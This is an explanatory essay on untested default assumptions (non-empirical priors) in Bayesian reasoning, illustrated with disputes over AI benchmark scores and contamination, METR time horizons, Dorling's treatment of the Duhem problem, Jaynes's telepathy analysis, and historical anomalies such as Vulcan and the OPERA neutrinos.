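# Non-empirical priors in AI timelines and capability assessments

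## What a non-empirical prior is

A prior is how probable someone considers a claim to be before seeing a given piece of evidence. Some priors rest on counts, as a doctor's does when she knows how common a disease is. A non-empirical prior, or default assumption, rests on a sense that it is natural, simple, or what everyone in the field assumes, and nobody has checked it with data that could have counted against it. These priors matter a good deal in work on artificial intelligence (AI), where forecasters have to make claims about systems that do not exist yet and testers have to decide what a surprising score means.

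### A disputed score

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) of unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best earlier score for any model was 2%, and Epoch AI estimated that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A month after the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose this until the day o3 was announced. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both problems and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalizing and whose solutions it would withhold.

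Two well-informed people interpreted the score in opposite ways. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought it was "legit". In a comment reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, he said he believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the figure until it had run its own test. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material, and Epoch AI planned to use the withheld set as a further safeguard once it was finished.

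In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer wrote that academic life had given Glazer a naive "default mental model" in which people do not lie, because a scientist caught lying loses everything. Romer argued that in a winner-take-all market, a lie only has to go undetected long enough for the liar to win. He suspected, without direct proof, that o3's score owed more to OpenAI's access than to the model's ability. He feared what is technically called contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data.

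Neither man had a count of how often AI companies inflate their scores. Both reasoned from incentives about the same company and contract, but they reached opposite default assumptions.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard way to write down what happened here. Alongside the prior it uses two more terms. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, or as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* puts it, the degree to which the hypothesis predicts the data. The posterior is how probable the hypothesis is once the evidence is in. For two rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a piece of evidence E, Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the relation between them in odds form:

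P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = ( P(H₁) / P(H₂) ) × ( P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) )

In words: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Let H₁ be the claim that OpenAI's test was clean, H₂ the claim that answers had leaked into it, and E the jump from 2% to 25%. Suppose two readers agree on the likelihoods, giving a jump that size a 5% chance in a clean test and a 50% chance in a leaky one. The likelihood ratio of clean to leaky is then 1 to 10. The trusting reader starts at 19 to 1 in favour of a clean test and ends at 19 to 10, or about 66%. The suspicious reader starts at even odds and ends at 1 to 10, or about 9%. These probabilities and odds are invented, but they show how two readers can change their odds by the same factor and still disagree about whether the test was clean.

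The rule takes the prior as given. People have long disputed where the prior should come from, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias, which they take to mean, roughly, that a person should spread belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Philosophers have long argued about that principle.

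A prior of zero is a special case because no evidence can raise it, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Romer came close to accusing Glazer of holding such a prior when he said Glazer was blind to the very possibility of deliberate deception. Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025) make a related point in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, where they reject the slogan "theory = prior" and treat a theory as a limit on which models a person will consider. A default can therefore affect a conclusion by excluding a hypothesis from consideration, and the list of hypotheses in the example above was incomplete. When OpenAI's later model GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, a preliminary analysis in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* traced the success to a 2011 preprint that let the model skip much of the intended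 work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, so the solution did not come from a leak, but it was also not quite the feat the problem was meant to test.

### The definition, and four things it is not

A non-empirical prior is a prior that someone holds because it seems natural, simple or customary, without having tested it against data that could have counted against it. It may still be true, and it stops being non-empirical once it is tested. For example, the assumption that OpenAI's FrontierMath scores do not come from leaked answers was an untested default in January 2025, but it has since undergone some tests that could have shown it to be false.

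The tests use problems that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI. If leaked answers explain the scores, a model should do much worse on those problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had never received five of the eight problems in Tier 4 (the hardest set) that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not have. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 comparison is cleaner because OpenAI has the text of every problem on the easier tiers, and Romer had pointed out that a company with the questions can pay mathematicians for the answers. But Tier 4 had only 48 problems, too few to rule out a modest effect.

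The record is less clear for o3 itself than for these later models. Romer had predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently, but Epoch AI published its own results on April 18, 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model scored about 10%, below the 25% OpenAI had first claimed. A suspicious reader could take the gap as confirmation, while a trusting one could answer that OpenAI had tested a version with more computing power. Epoch AI itself raised that possibility, along with a difference in the problem set. Philosophers call this difficulty the Duhem problem: a failed prediction does not reveal which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. Scores have since risen so much that 25% looks unremarkable, and OpenAI reports 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra. This makes it easier to believe in hindsight that o3 had real ability, but it does not settle how OpenAI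 got its number in 2024.

People easily confuse non-empirical priors with four other things, the first being measured base rates. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through an example in which one person in 15,000 has Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder, and a certain eye feature is ten times as common among people who have it. Someone with the eye feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. Here too the prior largely determines the result, but it is a frequency that a survey of patients could correct.

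AI has a few base rates of this sort. Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own runs of the same models and found that most agreed closely. This is evidence against AI companies routinely misreporting scores. It is weaker evidence against contamination, since a model that had seen the answers in training would score well in both runs.

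A definition is not a prior either, because it makes no claim that data could refute. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that the company defined this partly as intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Readers may find that definition too strict or too loose, but only the date can turn out wrong. A definition does affect which dates are plausible, though, so two forecasters who seem to hold different priors may only be using different definitions.

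Modelling conveniences are harder to classify. The research group METR fits a logistic curve, a simple curve with two parameters, to estimate how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. One of the work's main authors, writing for METR, gives three reasons: the method is easy to understand, there are too few tasks to support many more parameters, and the team has to run about 300,000 fits. He would prefer a more flexible curve where the data allow one. People can use the logistic curve without believing that success really follows it. The convenience becomes a non-empirical prior when a reader forgets why it is there, for instance by treating the curve's estimate for 80% success as a separate measurement from its estimate for 50%. Because the curve has only two parameters, one estimate largely determines the other.

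Last, there are precautionary rules for action. A laboratory may treat a model as able to help with an attack until tests rule it out, even if it thinks the chance is 5%. The rule reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be. Speakers can easily slide from "we must act as if" to "it probably is", and listeners can just as easily hear the second when the speaker meant only the first.

### Neighbouring ideas

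"Non-empirical prior" is not an established technical term. The closest term in AI forecasting is "semi-informative prior", which Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses to estimate when AI might match humans across most cognitive work.

Philosophers of science have written about much of this. They call observation theory-laden because what a reading shows depends on background claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading tells a doctor about a patient only if certain claims about thermometers are true, including some she may not know she is relying on. Imre Lakatos wrote of the "hard core" of a research programme, the claims its followers protect by blaming every failed prediction on something else. A non-empirical prior may be protected this way, or its holder might drop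 it as soon as someone pointed it out.

A non-empirical prior is trust that nobody has tried to justify. Despite the similar name, it is nearly the opposite of what the philosopher of physics Richard Dawid calls "non-empirical theory confirmation". Dawid asks how physicists can have grounds to trust a theory that no experiment has yet confirmed. He argues that evidence from outside the theory's own subject matter can count, such as physicists having searched hard for an alternative and found none. His proposal is contested. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) accepts that scientists need some non-empirical assessment, but it criticises his criteria and argues that scientists need rival theories most where experiments are scarce.

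### Is "trends usually continue" empirical?

Some assumptions are hard to classify as empirical or non-empirical. One is the maxim that trends usually continue. It has experience behind it, since many trends in prices, populations and computer speed lasted longer than sceptics expected. But the people who repeat it seldom have a list of trends drawn up by a rule fixed in advance, with a count of how many lasted another five years. They rely on the trends they remember, which are skewed toward those that lasted, because a trend has to last a while before anybody names it. The maxim is also too vague to settle whether a trend has continued when a quantity keeps growing at half its old speed.

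A proper count of past cases would help, but inferring the next case from past ones always requires an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a field trip on which a hundred ravens all turn out to be black. Whether that should make anyone more confident that the next raven will be black depends on the prior, because the basic rules of probability do not settle it.

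Whether a prior is empirical is a matter of degree, because every prior rests on some untested assumption and almost every prior has some contact with experience. A prior is more empirical when more data had a real chance of counting against it and when those data closely resemble the case at hand. The figure for Marfan syndrome does well on both criteria. The GPQA comparison does well on the first, but less well on the second when someone applies it to FrontierMath, where the developer owned the questions. "Trends usually continue" falls somewhere in the middle. Glazer's belief that OpenAI had no incentive to lie and Romer's belief that technology firms deceive when it benefits them were both near the non-empirical end when they wrote.

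### Timelines, evaluations and the 50% time horizon

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. When a news report quotes a single year, it is usually the median, here 2035, which doesn't show how wide the spread is. The level of ability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in many different ways.

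In a capability evaluation, researchers give a system a set of tasks and score the results. They want to learn about the system's capability, which is what it can do under suitable conditions, but they observe only what it did on one occasion, with particular instructions, software tools and computing time. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best a system can do, and a low score may reflect poor elicitation as much as low capability.

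The 50% time horizon connects the two, because many recent timelines start from it. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, or estimates the time where it has no measurement, and runs the AI system on the same tasks. It then fits the curve described above and reads off the task length at which success falls to 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

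The five hours refer to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes them much faster. It also fails half the time, so it is of little use for five-hour jobs where mistakes are costly. The tasks come mostly from software and research, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use.

METR's author puts more weight on the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, than on any single model's figure. A timeline has to extend that slope past the last data point, where the measurements are much less helpful. He notes that the AI Futures group's timelines model has a parameter for how far future growth will outpace a steady exponential. There are few data on this parameter, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer to anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

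## How a prior decides what an anomaly shows

An anomaly is a result that someone's assumptions made improbable. Epoch AI's score of about 10% for o3 was an anomaly for anyone who had accepted OpenAI's 25%, and they could not tell from the score alone which assumption to give up.

### The Duhem problem

As Worrall points out, the French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906, about thirty years before Karl Popper's work on falsifiability. Scientists can rarely derive a prediction from a theory without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works. If a theory T and an auxiliary assumption A together imply one result and the experimenters observe another, then at least one of T and A is false, but the experimenters cannot tell from logic alone which.

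Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, quotes Duhem's point that an experiment shows there is an error somewhere, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Duhem added that a physicist who blames one proposition is trusting all the others, and that the conclusion is justified only to the extent that this trust is.

Tests of AI systems have the same structure. Suppose a tester believes that a model can write a working database program, but it fails when she tests it. She expected success only because she also assumed that her instructions were clear, the software tools ran properly, the model had enough time, and the grading script would accept any correct program. The failure is evidence against her belief and these assumptions taken together, not against her belief alone.

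The Duhem–Quine thesis is also named after the American logician Willard Van Orman Quine, who extended Duhem's claim about physics to all knowledge, at one time including logic and mathematics. Duhem's narrower claim is enough to raise the problem discussed here.

### Dorling's calculation about the Moon

Scientists often agree on what to blame for a failed prediction. In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling tried to show that Bayes' rule could explain how they do this. His example was the Moon's secular acceleration, a slow, long-term speeding-up of its motion. Laplace had calculated the effect from Newton's theory, and his figure matched the observations. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected figure did not match.

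Astronomers treated the observations as a triumph for Newton while they seemed to agree with his theory, but as a minor embarrassment when they turned out to disagree, even though the observations hadn't changed. They blamed the disagreement on the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. (If the Earth's rotation slows, days get longer, and the Moon seems to speed up when astronomers time it by those days.) Many commentators had taken episodes like this as proof that scientists are dogmatic. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) argued that the astronomers had reasoned correctly, and simplified his original calculation.

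He gave Newton's theory T a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption A a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. That leaves four combinations, each with its own likelihood for the observed acceleration:

| Combination | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
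| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The first likelihood is zero because T and A together rule out the observation. If A is false, some poorly understood influence is disturbing the Earth's rotation, and the observed figure is about as likely whether Newton was right or wrong. Dorling had originally put that likelihood at 1/20, to allow for the precision of the measurement, but he realised the factor appears in every remaining row and cancels.

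The 1/50 applies if Newton was wrong and nothing was disturbing the Earth, so that a rival theory of gravity would have to produce the acceleration by itself. Most of the serious rivals could not. Many had laws that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, which produce no long-term acceleration. Theories in which gravity travels at a finite speed could produce one, but it tended to be far too large. Dorling guessed that a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer would have given about 2% of his belief in rival theories to ones that could produce the observed acceleration, and Dorling thought this figure was generous.

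The products add up to 0.4012. The cases where Newton's theory is true account for 0.36 of that, so the failed prediction lowers the theory's probability from 0.9 to 0.36/0.4012, or about 0.897. The cases where the auxiliary assumption is true account for 0.0012, so its probability falls from 0.6 to about 0.003.

### Why the theory escapes

An anomaly can count mainly against the more trusted of two assumptions. Dorling originally gave the difference in priors a large role, but by 1982 he had decided that it mattered much less. If the priors are swapped, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56 while the auxiliary assumption falls to 0.067. The theory loses little probability because its rivals cannot explain the result either.

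Crucial experiments are different because the main rival predicts the result that the theory got wrong. The bottom two rows of this table apply Dorling's formulas for such experiments to the same pairs of priors.

| Rivals that would explain the result | Theory, before and after | Auxiliary assumption, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 → 0.897 | 0.6 → 0.003 |
| 2% | 0.6 → 0.56 | 0.9 → 0.067 |
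| 2% | 0.9 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.165 |
| 100% | 0.9 → 0.78 | 0.6 → 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.6 → 0.13 | 0.9 → 0.78 |

When every rival theory explains the result, most of the blame does fall on the less trusted assumption. Dorling thought the social sciences were usually closer to this case. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. Nearly every rival theory had led people to expect a rise, so Marx's followers could not save his theory by pointing to some overlooked influence. A surprising AI test score is usually more like Marx's case than the Moon's, because several plausible explanations tend to predict it about equally well.

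A failed prediction can count in a theory's favour. The Einstein–de Haas experiment tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and the measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two. Physicists took the result as strong support for the idea anyway, because without such currents there was little reason to expect anything close to it. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

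### Does this solve Duhem's problem?

Mayo thinks it does not. She calls the calculation a "homework problem" in which one starts with the verdict scientists reached and finds probabilities that produce it. Someone who held all of Dorling's degrees of belief, but with the theory and the auxiliary assumption exchanged, would reach the opposite verdict, and Bayes' rule gives no way to tell which person is right. This is consistent with Dorling's finding that swapping the two priors changes little, because Mayo's exchange also swaps the likelihoods, including the 1/50 that accounts for most of the result.

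She also objects to the prior of 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 for every alternative to Newton, including those nobody had yet thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony had advised reserving much more for such unknown theories. Lowering the prior alone would not make the anomaly count much more against Newton, since a theory that starts at 0.5 falls only to 0.49 if the other numbers stay the same. But someone who takes unknown theories seriously has less reason to believe that only 2% of the alternatives could explain the Moon's motion.

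Mayo argues that astronomers should blame Newton's theory only if they have good evidence that the auxiliary assumption is not mistaken. They had no such evidence, so they were right to spare the theory. On her view they were not yet entitled to declare the auxiliary assumption false either, and giving it a posterior of 0.003 comes close to doing that. They needed to look for evidence about the tides.

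This objection has force if the calculation is supposed to tell scientists what to blame for an anomaly, but not if it is only supposed to make explicit what a verdict depends on. Hartmann (2024) takes a similar view of Bayesian methods generally. He doubts that Imre Lakatos would have been impressed by reconstructions like Dorling's, but he defends Bayesianism as a way of analysing scientific reasoning.

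In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens offered a different Bayesian treatment. He complained that the standard solution begs the question, because it needs likelihoods that a sceptic about the whole problem would refuse to grant. He asked what happens to a theory when a scientist learns only that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are not both true. The answer needs no likelihoods for the rival theories:

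P(T | not both T and A) = P(T) × ( 1 − P(A | T) ) / ( 1 − P(T and A) )

With Dorling's priors, the theory's probability falls to 0.9 × 0.4/0.46, or about 0.78, and the auxiliary assumption's falls to 0.13. These are the figures for a crucial experiment in the table above. Under this formula, the more a scientist trusts the auxiliary assumption, the more the anomaly lowers the theory's probability.

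Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens was relying on a much stronger idealisation than it seemed. His formula gives the theory's full posterior only if the result is exactly as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary assumption false as when the theory is false. In Dorling's example the relative likelihoods are 1 and about 0.41, so the condition fails. Strevens replied that they had misdescribed his proposal. He said he had meant to isolate the part of a result's effect on a theory that comes from refuting the combination of theory and auxiliary assumption, and to treat any other effect separately.

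It is reasonable to isolate that part, but people who face an anomaly need to know the total effect. For the Moon, the remaining part raises the theory's probability from 0.78 back up to 0.897. That part depends on how well the rivals explain the result, which a scientist has to judge from knowledge of the subject.

### Mrs Stewart's card guesses

A success can also be an anomaly, not just a failed prediction, and then the auxiliary assumption in doubt is often that the report is accurate. The physicist E. T. Jaynes examined such a case in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, part of his textbook *Probability Theory*. Soal and Bateman had reported in 1954 that Gloria Stewart guessed cards correctly 9,410 times in 37,100 trials. Chance would give one correct guess in five, or about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was more than 25 standard deviations above chance.

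Jaynes first compared two hypotheses: pure chance, and telepathy strong enough to give her observed success rate of f = 0.2536 where chance gives p = 0.2. For n trials, the likelihood ratio of telepathy to chance is

exp( n × [ f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p)) ] )

which comes to roughly 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put his own prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion, and a ratio that large overwhelms it. If chance and telepathy were the only possibilities, he would have had to accept telepathy.

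Jaynes did not accept telepathy as the explanation, because the report could have come about in other ways. Someone might have made mistakes in the records or left out the days when Mrs Stewart scored badly. She might have used a mirror, or the researchers might have invented the whole thing. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether deliberate or accidental. Many of them would make the reported score about as likely as telepathy would, so the data do not change their odds relative to telepathy.

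Suppose a reader gives deception a prior of one in a thousand and shares Jaynes's prior for telepathy. Deception then starts out ten million times as probable as telepathy and remains so after the report. Because the score makes chance an implausible explanation, the probability of deception rises from one in a thousand to near certainty, while that of telepathy reaches only about one in ten million.

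A lower score would have hurt the case for telepathy less. If Mrs Stewart had made 7,600 correct guesses, the best-fitting deception hypothesis would have fit the result only about 15 times better than chance, and the same reader would have put the probability of deception at about 1.5%. Jaynes concluded that increasingly striking results would not persuade scientists of telepathy unless its supporters first made all forms of deception, taken together, less probable than telepathy. He added that later investigations supported the suspicion of deception in the Soal experiments.

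This way of reasoning can also lead people to reject something true. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. Many, including Laplace, changed their minds only after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could examine. Similarly, other researchers at first did not believe Jaynes and his colleague G. L. Bretthorst when they developed a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought the researchers would have immediately believed a claim of a 50% improvement. He and Bretthorst overcame the disbelief by distributing free programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

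### How one report can drive two people apart

Laplace noticed that a report of a miracle lowers some people's belief in miracles and raises other people's. Jaynes, writing about telepathy, explained how both groups can be reasoning consistently. *E. T. Jaynes Explains Why People Aren’t Convinced by Climate Change Evidence* applies the same argument to the climate debate.

Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that an AI company has made a particular breakthrough, and then the company announces it. The first thinks the company would announce a real breakthrough with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1, so she moves to about 89%. The second thinks a company with a real breakthrough would probably keep it secret, announcing it with probability 0.2, while a company short of money would announce a false one with probability 0.5, so he moves to about 29%. The same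 announcement moved them in opposite directions because they disagreed about how likely the company was to announce a real or a false breakthrough.

Jaynes thought that scientists usually agree quickly because they trust each other's reports, and that people don't reach such agreement about political news because they assume that reporters select and distort. In a passage reproduced in *Ed Jaynes outta control* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jaynes supported this trust by claiming that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade. The post is right to treat this claim with alarm, because it presents a default assumption about scientists' honesty and competence as if it were a measured rate.

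### Two readers and one test score

The same arithmetic applies to a surprising AI test result. Suppose a model gets a high score on a test that earlier models failed, and two readers consider three explanations. The model may be capable, it may be contaminated (it lacks the ability, but the answers were in its training data), or it may be neither and the score was a fluke. The probability of a high score is 0.8 for a capable model, 0.8 for a contaminated one, and 0.01 for one that is neither. These figures and the readers' priors are illustrative.

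Reader A starts with 0.30 for capable, 0.10 for contaminated and 0.60 for neither. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.24, 0.08 and 0.006, which add up to 0.326. Her posterior for capable is 0.24/0.326, or about 74%. Reader B starts with 0.02, 0.20 and 0.78, and the same calculation gives him about 9% for capable and 87% for contaminated. The gap between their probabilities that the model is capable has grown from 28 percentage points to 65.

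More of the same evidence hardly helps. Suppose the model scores high on another test from the same possibly leaked source, with the same likelihoods. A rises to 75% and B stays at about 9%, and no number of further high scores on such tests can raise either above roughly those figures. Each high score makes a fluke less likely but doesn't change the odds of capable to contaminated, which remain 3 to 1 for A and 1 to 10 for B.

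If the second test uses newly written questions instead, a capable model still has a 0.8 probability of a high score, but a contaminated model's probability falls to 0.05. The probability for a model that is neither stays at 0.01.

| | Capable | Contaminated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A, before any test | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| after a high score on the first test | 74% | 25% | 2% |
| after a high score on new questions | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
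| Reader B, before any test | 2% | 20% | 78% |
| after a high score on the first test | 9% | 87% | 4% |
| after a high score on new questions | 61% | 38% | under 1% |

After one high score on new questions, B goes from thinking the model is almost certainly contaminated to thinking it is more likely capable than not. A second high score would raise his probability that it is capable to about 96%. If the first score had been low, A's probability would have fallen to about 37% and B's to about 2%. The new questions help because the rival explanations imply different scores on them. Jaynes's free programs worked for the same reason, since a fraudulent method would have failed on data that the doubters chose themselves.

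### Whether priors wash out

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by pointing out that enough evidence makes them irrelevant, or "washes them out". Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses a convergence theorem to argue that evidence can be expected to refute false hypotheses and support true ones. The new questions give a rough example. A capable model will usually score high on them, which multiplies the odds that it is capable rather than contaminated by 16, and occasionally score low, which divides those odds by almost 5. On average, each test multiplies the odds by about 6.7, so a reader who began at a million to one against would typically reach even odds after seven or eight independent tests.

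That is encouraging, as long as testers can keep producing independent tests on which the explanations disagree. People can write new test questions, though this costs money. AI timelines are harder to check this way because AI first reaches any given level of ability only once. Forecasters have to rely on what rival views imply about earlier events, and the views may imply much the same thing until late on.

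Convergence also fails for anyone who gives a hypothesis a prior of zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), the chapter that includes the telepathy example, Jaynes rejects zero as too dogmatic even for the claim that someone has perfect extrasensory perception. In practice, a hypothesis usually gets a prior of zero because nobody has listed it.

Statisticians can include a "catch-all" hypothesis that the true explanation is not on their list. But the catch-all has no clear likelihood, because nobody can work out how probable a high score would be under an explanation that nobody has thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes a possible cause of symptoms that doctors had been trying to explain without it. The doctors then have to move some probability from the catch-all to the disease, and they may interpret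 the evidence they already have differently. The preprint behind GPT-5.4 Pro's FrontierMath solution was also a possible explanation that was added late.

Finally, people may disagree about likelihoods. Both readers above agreed that a contaminated model had only a 0.05 probability of doing well on new questions. B might reply that the new questions resemble the old ones so closely that the true figure is 0.4. A high score would then take him from 9% to only about 17%, and if he chose 0.8, the odds between capable and contaminated would stay at 1 to 10. Two people who disagree this way can see the same results accumulate and never converge. Researchers can test the disputed likelihood by deliberately training a model on the old answers and measuring how well it does on the new questions.

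## What untested assumptions have done in the history of science

Bayes' rule shows how a default assumption affects the way scientists interpret an anomaly, but not whether the assumption was a good one. Anomalies whose cause scientists have since found can help us judge that. Scientists have sometimes been right to dismiss surprising results, although popular histories favour cases in which a lone scientist was right and everyone else was wrong. In one famous pair of cases, the same assumption led first to a success and then to a failure.

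### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from the path Newton's theory predicted. Either the theory was wrong or something they had left out was pulling on the planet. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both trusted Newton's theory, and each worked backwards from the drift to the position of an unseen planet. In September 1846 Johann Galle, searching from Berlin, found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

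Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) The wobble of the Earth's axis and the pull of the other planets explain nearly all of this, but in 1859 Le Verrier found 38 arcseconds that he could not account for. The astronomer Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. When a country doctor wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet was soon named Vulcan. Observers looked for it for decades, and a few thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein derived the 43 arcseconds from general relativity, with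 no extra planet.

Le Verrier reasoned about Mercury the same way he had about Uranus, and with better grounds, since the method had already led to Neptune. Revising Newton's law of gravity would not have been easy either. In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's extra motion would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but this change conflicted with the motion of the Moon. Until 1915 astronomers had no rival theory that explained Mercury's motion and also fit the other observations.

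Imre Lakatos thought scientists were entitled to protect the hard core of a research programme from anomalies as long as their adjustments kept predicting new facts that observers then found. He called such a programme progressive. If the adjustments only caught up with facts already known, he called the programme degenerating and thought its followers should worry. The prediction of Neptune was a clear example of a progressive adjustment. The prediction of Vulcan would have been one too if the planet had existed, but by the early twentieth century astronomers were proposing clouds of dust near the Sun whose density they could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit.

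The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a programme. A programme that looks degenerate may recover, so a scientist can always claim that it is reasonable to wait a little longer. Mercury's extra motion went unexplained for 56 years, and an astronomer in 1880 could not have used Lakatos's standard to decide whether to keep looking for Vulcan.

### The neutrinos that arrived early

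In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the result was based on more than 15,000 neutrinos from a beam sent from CERN, 730 km away, and their measured speed was 20 parts per million above that of light. The physicist Matt Strassler describes the claim as an arrival 60 nanoseconds early, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds.

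An effect six times its uncertainty exceeds the usual threshold in particle physics, which is five standard deviations. *Not Normal* (2016) attributes that threshold to experience with results that other researchers could not confirm. The OPERA team had looked for a fault for months without finding one, and they asked other physicists to help rather than claiming to have overthrown relativity.

Most physicists assumed that OPERA's measurement of faster-than-light neutrinos was wrong. A lot of evidence supported this assumption, though less at the relevant energies than one might expect. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) lists the earlier tests. Neutrinos from a 1987 supernova had matched the speed of light to within 2 parts per billion, so OPERA's effect was roughly 10,000 times too large to fit. But those neutrinos had less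 than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's. At higher energies, one experiment had ruled out only deviations above 40 parts per million, and another, MINOS, had measured an excess of 51 parts per million with an uncertainty of 29. Anyone who dismissed OPERA because of the supernova was also assuming that a neutrino's speed hardly depends on its energy. Relativity gave them good reason to assume this, but nobody had tested it closely in that range.

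In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got the same result from about 20 neutrinos. This ruled out an error in timing the beam's departure but did little to settle the dispute, because the new run used the same clock system at Gran Sasso.

An 8.3 km fibre carried a time signal from the surface to the underground detector. The team had measured its delay in 2006 and 2007, and when they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. A badly connected optical cable let less light reach the clock's receiver, which then responded late and made the neutrinos seem early. The team also found that an oscillator in the clock was running slightly fast, which pushed the result the other way. Newspapers reported that a loose wire had explained the anomaly, but Strassler objected that nobody could yet say so, since both errors were large, uncertain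 and opposite in direction.

The team dated the bad connection using cosmic-ray particles that had passed through both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' clocks had jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. With both corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing system, had meanwhile measured seven neutrinos and found none faster than light. In June 2012, CERN reported that four experiments had measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

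The physicists' default assumption about relativity was right. The trouble came from the team's much more mundane assumption that a delay measured in 2007 was still correct in 2011.

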